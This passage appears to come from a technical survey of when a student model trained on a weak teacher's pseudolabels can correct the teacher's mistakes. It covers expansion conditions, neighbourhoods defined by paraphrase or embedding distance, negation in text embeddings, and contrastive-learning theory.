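Text tasks differ greatly in how closely the label depends on the wording. Topic is among the easiest labels to preserve. Suppose a teacher assigns articles containing "bank" to finance and articles containing "river" to nature. It mislabels "Erosion has eaten away the bank below the village" as finance. A paraphrase that replaces "the bank" with "the river's edge" gets the right label, so the mislabelled sentence has a correctly labelled neighbour. Careless edits rarely change the topic, because even a sentence denying the erosion would still be about nature. They change sentiment more easily, as the deleted "not" showed, but faithful paraphrases preserve sentiment and can remove the word that caused the teacher's mistake.

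In entailment tasks, the input is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Suppose a teacher answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", and "entailment" otherwise. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", it mislabels the hypothesis "The students are not outdoors" but correctly labels the paraphrase "The students are indoors". So paraphrases can connect mislabelled inputs to correctly labelled ones in this task too.

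Label agreement is the harder part. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' examples, the premise mentions an elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair, and the hypothesis is that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise changes the label to "neutral", since the person could be a man. In most contexts one would accept that change as a harmless paraphrase. BERT, trained on 500,000 pairs, reached 90.4% accuracy on the original test pairs but only 54.3% on pairs with edited premises. A paraphrase model for this task has to take both sentences as input and preserve every detail that connects them.

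The third case is a teacher that grades solutions to mathematical problems as correct or incorrect. Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One solution uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. Another pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both give 5,050. A weak teacher that recognizes only the formula rejects every solution that uses pairing, whatever its wording.

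The formula solutions are then good points and the pairing solutions are bad points of the same class. A faithful paraphrase changes only the wording of an argument, so it never turns one kind of solution into the other. If the formula solutions make up more than the cut-off share q of the good points, they form a large set with no bad neighbours, and c is zero. Faithful paraphrases always share a label, but they don't connect the good points to the bad ones as the theorem requires. Changing the numbers in a problem and its solution together, for instance by summing to 200 instead of 100, would add neighbours, but they would still use the same argument. Paraphrases could help if the grader's mistakes came from clumsy wording.

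### Images whose labels depend on details

The advantage of images is largely limited to photographs in which one large object determines the label. *VisualFLIP* (2026) describes a benchmark of image pairs in which a small change reverses the answer to a question. In a diagram of a laser beam, for example, turning one mirror changes where the beam ends. The two diagrams differ in few pixels, so a neighbourhood based on pixel distance would join inputs with different labels, much as a neighbourhood based on changed words does for text.

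Gardner and colleagues include a related case from NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The experts made some of their edits by replacing a photograph, for instance with one that showed a different number of dogs. Cropping a dog out of the picture would change the answer in the same way. Over all edits to sentences and photographs, the accuracy of LXMERT, a model trained on images and text, fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it was right about every version of an example in only 30.1% of cases.

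Fine-grained classes have this problem even when no question accompanies the image. If two bird species differ only in the colour of a wing stripe, a colour change can make one look like the other, and a crop can remove the stripe. In the classes that strong crops harmed most, about half of the confusions involved fine-grained classes.

In a medical scan, the label may depend on a tumour that fills a tiny part of the image. A crop that misses the tumour can be identical to a crop of a healthy scan, which makes the two scans neighbours even though their labels differ. Mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the right, as in a rare condition with its own diagnosis. Colour changes can matter for stained tissue, because pathologists use the stain to see what to look for. Small shifts and mild noise are safer but connect fewer scans. Someone who knows how doctors read the images has to choose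 the transformations, so the choice depends on the meaning of the input almost as much as it does for text.

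## What changes when neighbours are defined by distance in an embedding space?

With a pretrained model, one can define neighbours in the same way for photographs and text, without a list of augmentations or a paraphrase model. Choose a radius r and let N(x) contain every input whose embedding lies within r of the embedding of x:

N(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ r},

where φ(x) is the embedding of x. Lang and colleagues offer this definition as an example, although they measured expansion with paraphrases. The relation is symmetric, as the theorems require, because distance is the same in both directions. Checking whether two given inputs are neighbours takes one computation, whereas with crops or paraphrases one has to search for a transformation that connects them.

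### Model, layer, metric and radius

The definition leaves four choices open, including the model and the layer, and each can change which inputs are neighbours. The layer matters because a network computes a vector at every layer, and two texts may be close at one and far apart at another.

The text given to the embedding model also affects which examples are neighbours. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 embeddings for Spouse, a task of deciding whether two people named in a news sentence are married. The same sentence can occur several times in the data, with different pairs of people and different labels. These copies have the same embedding, so they are neighbours at every radius. Adding the question "Are [person 1] and [person 2] spouses?" to the end of each sentence separates them. It also raised the method's F1 score, which balances missed cases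 against false alarms, from 48.5 to 52.2. Putting the question at the beginning gave 50.2.

The third choice is the metric. Many text models are used with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If all embeddings have length 1, it determines the distance:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of √0.2, or about 0.45, and a similarity of 0.99 to about 0.14.

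The last choice is the radius, and a good value for one model may be useless for another. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared ten embedding models on pairs of sentences that people had rated as unrelated or nearly so. Most models gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 models gave them similarities between 0.6 and 1. A radius of 0.45 would exclude such pairs under most models but could include some under E5.

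### When a linear probe is consistent

Suppose the student is a linear probe on φ. It computes a score s(x) = w · φ(x) + b and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. For any neighbour x′ of x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|s(x′) − s(x)| = |w · (φ(x′) − φ(x))| ≤ r‖w‖.

If |s(x)| is greater than r‖w‖, every neighbour's score has the same sign as s(x), so the student is consistent at x. The distance from φ(x) to the decision boundary is |s(x)| / ‖w‖, so the condition means that φ(x) is more than r from the boundary.

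The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because part of the ball around φ(x) may lie across the boundary without containing the embedding of any real text. The share of points within r of the boundary is therefore an upper bound on the student's inconsistency I. One can estimate this bound from a sample without generating any neighbours, which is not possible when neighbours are defined by paraphrase.

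Small radii are easy to satisfy. For a probe trained by logistic regression with ‖w‖ = 10, a radius of 0.1 requires a score above 1 (a predicted probability of 73%), and a radius of 0.45 requires a score above 4.5 (about 99%).

A example with ten negative reviews illustrates both effects of the radius r. The reviews lie on a line at distances 0.3, 0.4, and so on up to 1.2 from the student's decision boundary. The teacher mislabels the reviews at 0.5 and 1.0, and the student labels all ten correctly. We count every review within r of the boundary as inconsistent and apply Lang and colleagues' theorem for covered points.

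| Radius r | Expansion factor c | Inconsistent share I | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | just under 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | just under 1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | just under 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

At a radius of 0.1, half of the good points have no bad neighbour, so only the triangle inequality applies. At 0.2, each bad point has four good neighbours of its own. Larger radii add more neighbours, but c cannot rise further because the neighbourhood of the full set of good points already contains every bad point. Larger radii also make the reviews nearest the boundary inconsistent. At 0.4, the student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent on four reviews out of ten. This is more than the theorem allows, so only the triangle inequality applies again.

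### Is it circular to use the student's own embedding?

Measuring distance in the embedding that the student uses seems to assume part of what one wants to prove. A linear probe's score changes gradually as the embedding changes, so the probe is consistent at every point far enough from its boundary, whatever the embedding represents.

But consistency alone guarantees nothing. Suppose a student embeds each review as a list of how often each word occurs, and has learned the two-word rule, with a positive weight on "incredible" and an equal negative weight on "horrible". Two texts with different word counts are at least 1 apart, so for any r below 1 the student is consistent everywhere, but no bad point has a good neighbour and c is zero. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" moves the embedding by √2, or about 1.41. With a radius that large, a good and a bad review can be neighbours, but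 the student gives them opposite labels.

The theorem is informative only if the embedding places bad points near good points of the same class and away from the other class. Contrastive pretraining, which gave Lang and colleagues' student its embedding, may do this, but that has to be tested on each task. The argument is not circular as long as the embedding is frozen before the student sees any pseudolabels, because the neighbourhood then cannot depend on the teacher's mistakes.

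Defining neighbours by embedding distance shifts most of the explanation to pretraining. In the extreme case, the embedding maps each of the two classes to a single point, with the two points far apart. Every condition then holds for a suitable distance threshold r, but only because pretraining has already solved the task.

Fine-tuning causes this circularity in practice, because it changes the embedding while the student learns from the teacher. A student that copies every pseudolabel may end up with all "incredible" reviews on one side of its embedding space and all "horrible" reviews on the other. With neighbours defined in that space, the student is perfectly consistent, but c is zero. The theorem also requires a single N for every student in the hypothesis class, so students should not each define their own neighbours. One can instead use the embedding from before fine-tuning, but then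 the simple margin condition doesn't apply and consistency has to be measured.

Another option is to measure distance in a separate model's embedding, ψ. This gives every student the same neighbours, including students that use word counts. If ψ places the "incredible" and "horrible" versions of a review close together, the word-count student labels them differently, so the failure shows up in its consistency and not in c.

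When neighbours are defined by embedding distance, it is no longer easy to show that a linear probe is consistent. If the distance between any two texts in φ is at most L times their distance in ψ, the probe is consistent wherever |s(x)| exceeds Lr‖w‖. But there is usually no reason to expect a small L for two networks trained separately, because two texts that are very close in one model may be far apart in the other.

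### Do nearby embeddings share a label?

Chen and colleagues measured how often the true label changes between points within a given distance of each other. Their task was to recognize videos of basketball from single frames, and they compared raw pixels with embeddings from three networks, CLIP, BiT-M and ResNet-101. Labels changed least often between nearby embeddings from CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. CLIP embeddings also gave the best results when used to improve weak labels.

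The Liger method starts from several hand-written rules. When a rule abstains on an example, Liger finds the nearest example that the rule does label and copies that label if the distance is below a threshold. Copying labels this way, without Liger's other component, raised accuracy from 83.6% to 94.0% on spam comments and from 78% to 96% on the sentiment of tweets about the weather.

Chen and colleagues also prove that how much accuracy copying can lose depends on how many labelled examples have an unlabelled example of another class within the threshold. This is close to Wei and colleagues' separation condition. But the experiments are less strict, because copying uses only the nearest labelled example, while consistency involves every neighbour. The experimenters also used a small set of true labels to tune the thresholds.

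If the teacher's label is wrong, copying it to an uncovered example spreads the mistake. In another comparison relevant to this problem, Chen and colleagues combined the rules into one teacher and trained two simple students on its labels, both using the same frozen embeddings. One student takes a vote among the nearest training examples (kNN), and the other is a linear layer. The researchers also trained a kNN classifier on the small set of true labels. The scores are accuracies for the first two tasks and F1 for the rest.

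| Task | Teacher | kNN, teacher's labels | Linear, teacher's labels | kNN, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 72.8 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Weather tweets | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Spouse | 47.0 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 21.6 |
| Basketball | 27.9 | 33.3 | 48.9 | 64.4 |
| TV commercials | 88.4 | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.0 |
| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 73.2 |

On spam comments, voting among neighbours works well when the labels are true and badly when they come from the teacher. This suggests that nearby comments usually share a true label but also share the teacher's mistakes. A vote reproduces a mistake when most nearby labels are wrong. The linear student uses one boundary for the whole dataset, so it cannot fit every local cluster of mistakes. It outperforms the teacher on five of the six tasks.

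The comparison does not isolate correction, because the scores include examples on which the rules abstain and the two kNN classifiers learned from different sets of examples. It still shows that a linear student can succeed where a vote among collected neighbours fails.

### Neighbours in the sample and in the population

Label propagation depends even more on collected neighbours. It builds a graph that joins nearby examples, keeps the known labels fixed, and gives every other example a value f between 0 and 1. These values minimize the sum of (fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all edges, so each unlabelled example gets the average value of its neighbours. If no path connects an example to a known label, the method cannot infer its label.

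*Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2022) built such graphs from distances between BERT embeddings for text and ResNet embeddings for images. Starting from 100 true labels, propagation covered only 12% of the training examples in a set of YouTube comments, 9% in a set of text messages, and 1.6% in CDR, a set of biomedical texts. These percentages seem to include the 100 labelled examples.

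The labels were almost always correct on the examples they reached. Pukdee and colleagues count each uncovered example as half correct, and the accuracies they report (56.0%, 54.7% and 50.8%) are what they would get if every covered example were correct. Adding edges would let the labels reach more examples but could also connect examples with different labels.

They therefore combined the graph with weak rules, adding a penalty for values that differ from the rules' labels. Their error bound groups examples by how many edges separate them from a true label. For each group, it takes a weighted average of two quantities, one based on how often edges join examples with different labels and the other on the teacher's error rate. A larger penalty gives the second quantity more weight. Errors on examples further from the true labels can matter a great deal if most edges lead away from those labels.

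On the YouTube comments, pseudolabels from the rules alone were 76.0% accurate. Smoothing the rules' combined label over the graph left accuracy at 76.0%, but entering each rule separately, with its own weight, raised it to as much as 89.5%. Most of the improvement therefore appears to come from combining the rules better rather than from the graph itself.

Lang and colleagues contrast their work with that of Pukdee and colleagues because their own theorem, like that of Wei and colleagues, concerns the population and does not require neighbours in the sample. So 12% coverage does not show that expansion fails. But accurate nearest neighbours in a sample don't show that labels agree throughout the population. For example, a collected dataset seldom contains both a sentence and its exact negation, so the neighbours found in it would rarely include such pairs.

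### Negation and antonyms

Cao tested such pairs by taking sentences from a standard collection and negating them automatically. For example, people had rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Under the embedding model gte-base, the second sentence has a similarity of 0.82 to this paraphrase and 0.94 to its own negation. The corresponding distances are 0.60 and 0.35, so any radius that admits the paraphrase also admits the negation.

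Across many such triples, the models had to pick the paraphrase over the negation. The encoder that Lang and colleagues used for their student, all-mpnet-base-v2, succeeded in 71% of cases, and eight newer models averaged 77%. In the 29% of cases where all-mpnet-base-v2 failed, any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the negation.

A harder test offered three candidates and used antonyms as well as added or removed negations. On this test, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%, slightly worse than guessing. The eight newer models averaged 59%, and the best of the larger models, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also describes existing text encoders as placing negated sentences too close to their originals.

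This is a problem for consistency even when the student labels negated sentences correctly. If a linear probe gives two texts opposite labels and both lie more than r from its boundary, their embeddings must be more than 2r apart. For r = 0.45, their similarity must be below 0.6. In Cao's tests, sentences and their negations had similarities between 0.6 and 1 for every model. A probe that correctly labels both "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" must therefore place at least one of them within 0.45 of its boundary.

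A much smaller radius may avoid the difficulty, because the embeddings do contain the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in the text encoder of a vision-language model, adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. The direction of this shift was fairly similar across concepts (average cosine 0.62), and a linear probe can use such a direction to tell the text with "not" from the text without it. But if the embeddings have length 1, the two texts are only about 0.31 apart, so at least one must lie within about 0.16 of the probe's boundary. A radius that small may also exclude the good neighbours of a bad point.

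One can also change the metric, as Cao does by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. With weights learned from 200 examples, all-mpnet-base-v2's score on the antonym test rose from 32% to 45%, and the newer models' average rose from 59% to 74%. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* instead describes fine-tuning the encoder on contrasting sentences written by a language model. Both approaches change which texts are neighbours without using labels from the student's task. However, one has to know that negation matters for the task, as it does for sentiment but hardly for topic.

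The problem may also be less severe for film reviews than for single sentences. Negating one sentence in a long review probably moves the embedding only slightly, but it often leaves the overall sentiment unchanged too, so the problem is more likely to affect short reviews.

### Points with easy and hard patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* uses similarity between embeddings to look for the data that let a student correct its teacher. The paper distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can learn. A review that calls a film "horrible" and mocks it with subtle irony contains both. The teacher labels it correctly because of "horrible", and the student can learn from it how ironic reviews sound. The student can then use this on reviews that contain only irony, on which the teacher is unreliable. The paper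 calls data points with both patterns overlap points, and it calls their share of the data the overlap density.

The theorem is a version of Lang and colleagues' result in which good overlap points expand to bad points with only the hard pattern. Within one class, let ε be the teacher's error rate on all hard-only points, and let E and D be the student's error and its disagreement with the teacher there. Let D₀ and I₀ be the student's disagreement and inconsistency on the good overlap points. Then

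E ≤ D + ε − 2cε(1 − D₀ − I₀).

This has the same form as E ≤ D + α − 2k, where k was the share of points that are bad and that the student corrects. Suppose the teacher errs on 40% of hard-only points and the student labels all of them correctly, so D is also 0.4. With c = 0.8 and D₀ = I₀ = 0.05, the student's error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.22, well below the teacher's 0.4.

In real data, nobody knows which points contain which patterns, so the paper proposes a detection method. The method labels points as hard-only if the teacher has low confidence on them. It then scores each remaining point by its greatest absolute cosine similarity to any hard-only point, and labels high-scoring points as overlap and the rest as easy-only. An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in the sorted values sets the confidence and score thresholds. The method computes similarities from the last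 layer of a neural network, which gave clearer signals than the raw inputs.

This score does not define a neighbourhood in the sense used so far. It uses the absolute value of the cosine, so two embeddings with a cosine of −0.9 score as highly as two with a cosine of 0.9, even though the first pair are almost as far apart as unit vectors can be. Taking the absolute value makes sense in the paper's theoretical model, where the two classes are mirror images and opposite vectors contain the same pattern with opposite labels. But expansion requires neighbours of the same class, so a high score does not show that an overlap point has a hard-only neighbour it could help to correct.

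The main experiments used a small language model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, as the teacher and a linear probe on Llama 3 8B as the student, on 19 datasets. The student trained on samples of fixed size in which the share of detected overlap points ranged from 0% to 100%. A similar test used nine datasets labelled by combined rules, with a small neural network as the student. Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap points and sometimes approached that of a student trained on true labels. On other datasets the student's accuracy stayed close to the teacher's or fell below it, which the paper attributes to too few overlap points or to errors in detecting them.

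A second application is choosing between sources of new data. The algorithm repeatedly samples from the source with the highest score, which is the source's estimated overlap density plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried. When one source had 90% overlap and another had 10%, this produced better students than random sampling on Amazon reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, but not on every dataset.

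More accurate labels alone could improve the student, which would be a simpler explanation of these results. The teacher is by definition confident on overlap points, so their labels are probably more accurate. The points they replace include the hard-only ones, which make up between 35% and 90% of the non-overlap points in the 19 datasets. Raising the share of overlap points therefore also removes many wrong labels.

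Simulations with known patterns do separate the two explanations. The student improved on hard-only points when the experimenters added overlap points, but not when they added easy-only points, whose labels are mostly correct. Detection errors did the most harm when they added hard-only points to the selected data, while easy-only points did little harm until they made up about 30% of it. A comparable test on real data would replace overlap points with easy-only points on which the teacher is equally confident. If the student still did better with the overlap points, cleaner labels could not be the whole explanation.

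## Why does the expansion that matters depend on the student?

When each bad review among the ten had only one good neighbour, the expansion factor c was 0, because six of the eight good reviews had no bad neighbour. That calculation considered every possible set of good reviews, but the theorem of Lang and colleagues requires a set to expand only if some student in the hypothesis class can generate it. So c can be 0 for one kind of student and close to 1 for another, even with the same reviews and links.

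### The sets that have to expand

Let F be the hypothesis class, y(x) the true label of x, and R(f) the set of inputs at which the student f is consistent. For any set B of inputs, Lang and colleagues define two families of subsets:

M(B, F) = all sets {x ∈ B ∩ R(f) : f(x) ≠ y(x)}, one for each f in F

M′(B, F) = all sets {x ∈ B ∩ R(f) : f(x) = y(x)}, one for each f in F

Each student contributes its consistent mistakes to M and its consistent correct answers to M′. For pseudolabel correction, B is the set of good points, and only the sets in M′ must expand into the bad points. The bound for uncovered examples uses both families, with the uncovered points as B.

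Now suppose that the reviews form two groups of five, and that every student in F must give all five reviews in a group the same label. Each group contains four good reviews and one bad one, and its only link joins the bad review to one of the good ones. A student can get all eight good reviews right, or the four in either group, or none. The four in either group are half of the good reviews and have half of the bad ones as neighbours, while all eight have both, so c rises from 0 to just under 1, although no link has changed. The six good reviews without bad neighbours no longer matter, because no student gets exactly those six right.

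For a student that disagrees with the teacher on two of the ten reviews, the guaranteed error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The earlier guarantee was looser because it also covered a student that mislabels both linked pairs and gets the other six reviews right, and this class contains no such student.

Removing students from F can raise c but cannot lower it, because fewer sets have to expand, but the remaining students may fit the pseudolabels badly. For example, if F contains only the student that calls every review negative, c is just under 1 for the negative reviews. On the positive reviews, this student disagrees with every correct pseudolabel, so it exceeds the theorem's limit on disagreement.

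The theorem can also fail to account for corrections that come from the hypothesis class alone. If we remove the last two links, c is 0 even for the students that label whole groups. But negative is still the label that best fits the teacher's labels in both groups, so training still produces a student that gets every review right. We could account for this by using the restriction on the students to define the links, so that two reviews are neighbours whenever every student in F gives them the same label. All students would then be consistent by definition, and c would again be just under 1.

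For a large neural network, this definition would give almost no neighbours, since some setting of the weights separates nearly any two inputs. It becomes more useful if F contains only the students that training produces. Lang and colleagues allow this restriction when training is deterministic once the data are fixed. F then need only contain the students that result from some training sample.

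### A student that can copy the rule

In the IMDb experiment, Lang and colleagues compared the SentenceBERT probe with a bag-of-words student, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Trained on true labels, this student reached 84.9% accuracy, not far below the probe's 89.4%. Its hypothesis class therefore contains good sentiment classifiers. Training on the two-word teacher's labels did not find one, as these accuracies show:

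| Reviews | Teacher | Bag of words | SentenceBERT probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Covered, positive | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Uncovered, negative | abstains | 100% | 85.8% |
| Uncovered, positive | abstains | 0% | 74.9% |
| All | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The bag-of-words student can reproduce the teacher's labels exactly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then has no training error left that it could reduce by learning that "boring" suggests a negative review. Reviews with neither word all get the same score and therefore the same label, which was negative in this experiment. A penalty on large weights, which Lang and colleagues mention as a remedy, can help because it favours spreading the weight over other words that often accompany "horrible". They apparently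 used such a penalty for both students, but it was too weak to stop the bag-of-words student from copying the teacher's rule.

Paraphrase neighbours do not help this student. When a paraphrase replaces "an incredible burden" with "a horrible burden", the student changes its label, so it is inconsistent at both reviews. Almost every covered review has such a paraphrase. The student's set in M′ includes only consistent points, so it is nearly empty, and the student is too inconsistent for the theorem to apply. Paraphrases that keep the two words in place would make the student more consistent, but they would not connect good points to bad ones. The same conflict arises for any student that copies its teacher, because such a student gives different labels to the good and bad points of a class.

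This student also shows how much the bounds depend on the inconsistency term, which Lang and colleagues left out when calculating them. They report no expansion factor for the bag-of-words student, but their procedure would give a value of 1, because the student correctly labels every good review and every rewritten bad review, which contains the right word. With D = 0 and α = 0.11, the simple bound without the inconsistency term would be 0.11 × (1 − 1.5), or about −0.06, but the student's actual error on covered negative reviews is about 0.11. The bound fails despite high measured expansion and a perfect fit to the pseudolabels because the student is not consistent.

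### When no two inputs share a view

The SentenceBERT probe avoids copying the rule because of its embedding, which comes from contrastive pretraining. HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee for such embeddings depends on how the augmentation graph is connected and assumes that the encoder can represent the graph's leading eigenvectors. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) object in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that such guarantees are vacuous when augmentations of different inputs barely overlap, although contrastive learning can still work then.

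Their proof considers N equally likely inputs, half in each of two classes, with no shared views. For any encoder, giving all views of an input their average embedding does not increase the contrastive loss. Randomly exchanging the embeddings of different inputs then leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss compares each input with every other in the same way, but it can scatter the classes. There are nearly 2^N ways to assign the two labels evenly to the N embeddings, whereas linear probes on d dimensions can produce only about N^d labellings. If d is much smaller than N/log N, some exchange therefore leaves even the best probe with an error close to ½.

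So for every good encoder there is a nearly useless one with equal or lower loss. A guarantee that depends only on the augmentations, the loss and the embedding dimension has to hold for both encoders, so the performance it guarantees cannot be much better than guessing.

A little overlap between the views of different inputs does not help much. Suppose a classifier that guesses which input a view came from is wrong only a fraction τ of the time. Saunshi and colleagues show that if the embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are inputs, 1 − λ is at most about 2τ. This is the denominator in HaoChen and colleagues' error bound, δ/(1 − λ), where δ is the chance of misjudging the class from a single view. With τ = 0.5%, the bound is at least about 100δ, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10% requires a δ of about 0.1% or less.

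Saunshi and colleagues first demonstrate the problem on artificial inputs with 50 coordinates, each either 1 or −1. The label depends on the first ten coordinates. Augmentation leaves those ten unchanged and multiplies the other 40 by a random number between 0 and 1. This preserves the signs, so no two inputs share a view.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
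| Constructed to be perfect | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss, yet it gives the best probe of the trained encoders. It cannot extract the sign of a coordinate, so any output that uses the last 40 coordinates changes with the random factor t. The agreement between two views on such an output is E[t]²/E[t²] = (1/4)/(1/3), or ¾, compared with 1 for the first ten coordinates. The loss therefore favours the first ten, which determine the label. An encoder that can take signs gets perfect agreement from all 50 coordinates, so the loss does not favour the first ten.

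### Photographs and news articles

To test whether real augmentations overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class an augmented view came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views of those images. They conclude that standard augmentations may be closer to having no overlap than people think. But HaoChen and colleagues make their assumption about the population of all possible images, and they expect hardly any overlap in a sample. Telling 5,000 images apart is much easier than telling apart the whole population, so this test doesn't settle whether their assumption holds.

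Another experiment avoids this difficulty by removing the overlap from the population itself. Saunshi and colleagues replaced 16 pixels in every view with a code computed from the original image, so all views of an image share a code, and views of different images almost never do. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions) reached a much lower contrastive loss than ResNet-18, but probes on their embeddings did little better than guessing. ResNet-18 did not use the code, and its probe accuracy hardly changed. The loss and accuracy were both measured on unseen images, so overfitting to the training images does not explain the difference.

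With the usual augmentations and no code, the three architectures performed about equally well, and the gaps between them grew when the experimenters removed random crops and flips. Architecture can still matter when augmentation is strong, because a low loss alone does not make an embedding useful. Saunshi and colleagues showed this by deliberately training a slightly modified ResNet to a low loss and poor probe accuracy under the full set of augmentations. They subtracted the average embedding of an image's class before computing the loss, which requires the true labels, so nobody would train an encoder this way by accident.

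The text experiments used AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and three encoders trained from scratch: a bag-of-words encoder, which averages learned word vectors, a recurrent network (GRU) and a transformer. Bag of words reached about 90% accuracy under every augmentation, even though its contrastive loss was somewhat higher. When augmentation deleted a random 30% of the words, the transformer reached a very low loss but its probe failed. When each view was either the first or the second half of an article, the recurrent network failed as well. Both improved greatly once the full article could also serve as a view. An explanation based on overlap would predict that they get worse, because this change makes different articles less likely to share a view.

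### Clusters that a network cannot split

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the objection and change the assumption. HaoChen and colleagues required every cluster of views to be well connected. In the new theory, a cluster may fall into many disconnected pieces, provided that no encoder in the hypothesis class can separate them. For a cluster S and a function g that the encoder and a linear probe can compute together, they define

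Q(g) = E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] / E[(g(x) − g(x′))²],

where x and x⁺ are a positive pair within S, and x and x′ are independent views from S. If g takes one value on one disconnected piece and another value on the rest, Q(g) is 0. The assumption is that Q(g) is at least some β > 0 for every such g. In the 50-coordinate example, take all views with the same first ten coordinates as a cluster. Each view's source is a separate piece, so β is 0 for unrestricted encoders. For linear ones it is ¼, the shortfall from perfect agreement calculated above.

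An encoder that can represent almost nothing would easily satisfy this condition alone, so HaoChen and Ma also require some encoder in the class to give each cluster its own output. If all clusters are equally large and a small fraction *a* of positive pairs cross between clusters, the best probe has a mean squared error of at most roughly *a*/β. Linear encoders fail the extra requirement in the 50-coordinate example because they cannot single out one of the 1,024 combinations of the first ten coordinates. A more general theorem covers this case because it requires only that the encoder can represent the few functions on which the label depends.

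In a variant of the example where the label is one of the first ten coordinates, a ten-dimensional linear encoder allows a perfect probe, but an unrestricted encoder can minimize the loss and still leave the probe no better than predicting zero everywhere. This can happen with any number of dimensions up to 2^49, or about 560 trillion.

This answers the logical part of the objection, because the guarantee can hold even when no two inputs share a view. It is less clear what would stop a real network from splitting a cluster. Smoothness is one candidate, because a network whose output changes slowly must give nearby inputs similar outputs, even if no augmentation connects them. HaoChen and Ma prove a guarantee for this case, but it requires clusters far more compact than photographs of dogs are in pixel space. With ten clusters and ten classes, their formula gives a mean squared error below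 0.1 only if each cluster's diameter is less than about 1/200 of the distance between clusters.

HaoChen and Ma also tested four architectures on CIFAR-10. They trained encoders with m outputs, rescaled the outputs to be uncorrelated and equally large, and measured the mean squared distance between the embeddings of a positive pair. For a division into m equal clusters, this mean is twice the share of positive pairs that fall in different clusters.

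| Outputs m | Vision transformer | Wide ResNet | ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.168 | 0.138 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| 300 | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.459 | 0.521 |

HaoChen and Ma read the low values at m = 10 as a sign that the networks can represent about ten clusters, and the high values at m = 300 as a sign that they cannot split the data much more finely. The second inference is weak. Even for an unrestricted encoder, the best achievable value can only rise with m, because positive pairs agree no better on each added output than on the earlier ones. If different images never share a view, an unrestricted encoder would score 0 at m = 300, and the architecture would explain the whole rise. If views do overlap, the rise may instead occur because the graph itself has few clusters. The two sides disagree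 about which case holds, and the experiment cannot distinguish them. Training may also have missed better divisions, and HaoChen and Ma call the test a crude surrogate.

HaoChen and Ma's theory also requires the embedding to have exactly as many dimensions as there are clusters (or label-relevant functions) that the encoder can represent. With more dimensions, the encoder may fill them with irrelevant features and leave out useful ones. Something similar may have happened on AG News, where the recurrent network trained on half-articles did almost as well as bag of words when its embedding had two dimensions but poorly when it had 128. Because the theory considers only the architecture, it cannot explain why weight decay raised the two-layer network's accuracy from 74.1% to 89.5%. HaoChen and Ma leave the effect of the optimizer to future work.

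More data would not remove the dependence on the encoder. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the training pairs do not meet a diversity condition, the contrastive loss recovers the structure behind the data only if the encoder is suitably constrained, however large the dataset is.

Whether a constraint is suitable depends on the task. The bag-of-words encoder for AG News and the bag-of-words student for IMDb can both only add up contributions from single words. On AG News, that limit seems to have kept the encoder from using details that identify an article but are unrelated to its topic. On IMDb, the student could still copy the teacher, because the teacher's rule is also a sum of this kind. The same paraphrases that may connect mistakes to correct labels for a SentenceBERT probe leave the bag-of-words student inconsistent almost everywhere. One can therefore judge a neighbourhood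 only together with a hypothesis class. The class has to contain an accurate student and exclude the student that copies the teacher, either through its limits or through the requirement of consistency.

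## Can a randomly initialized student correct its teacher?

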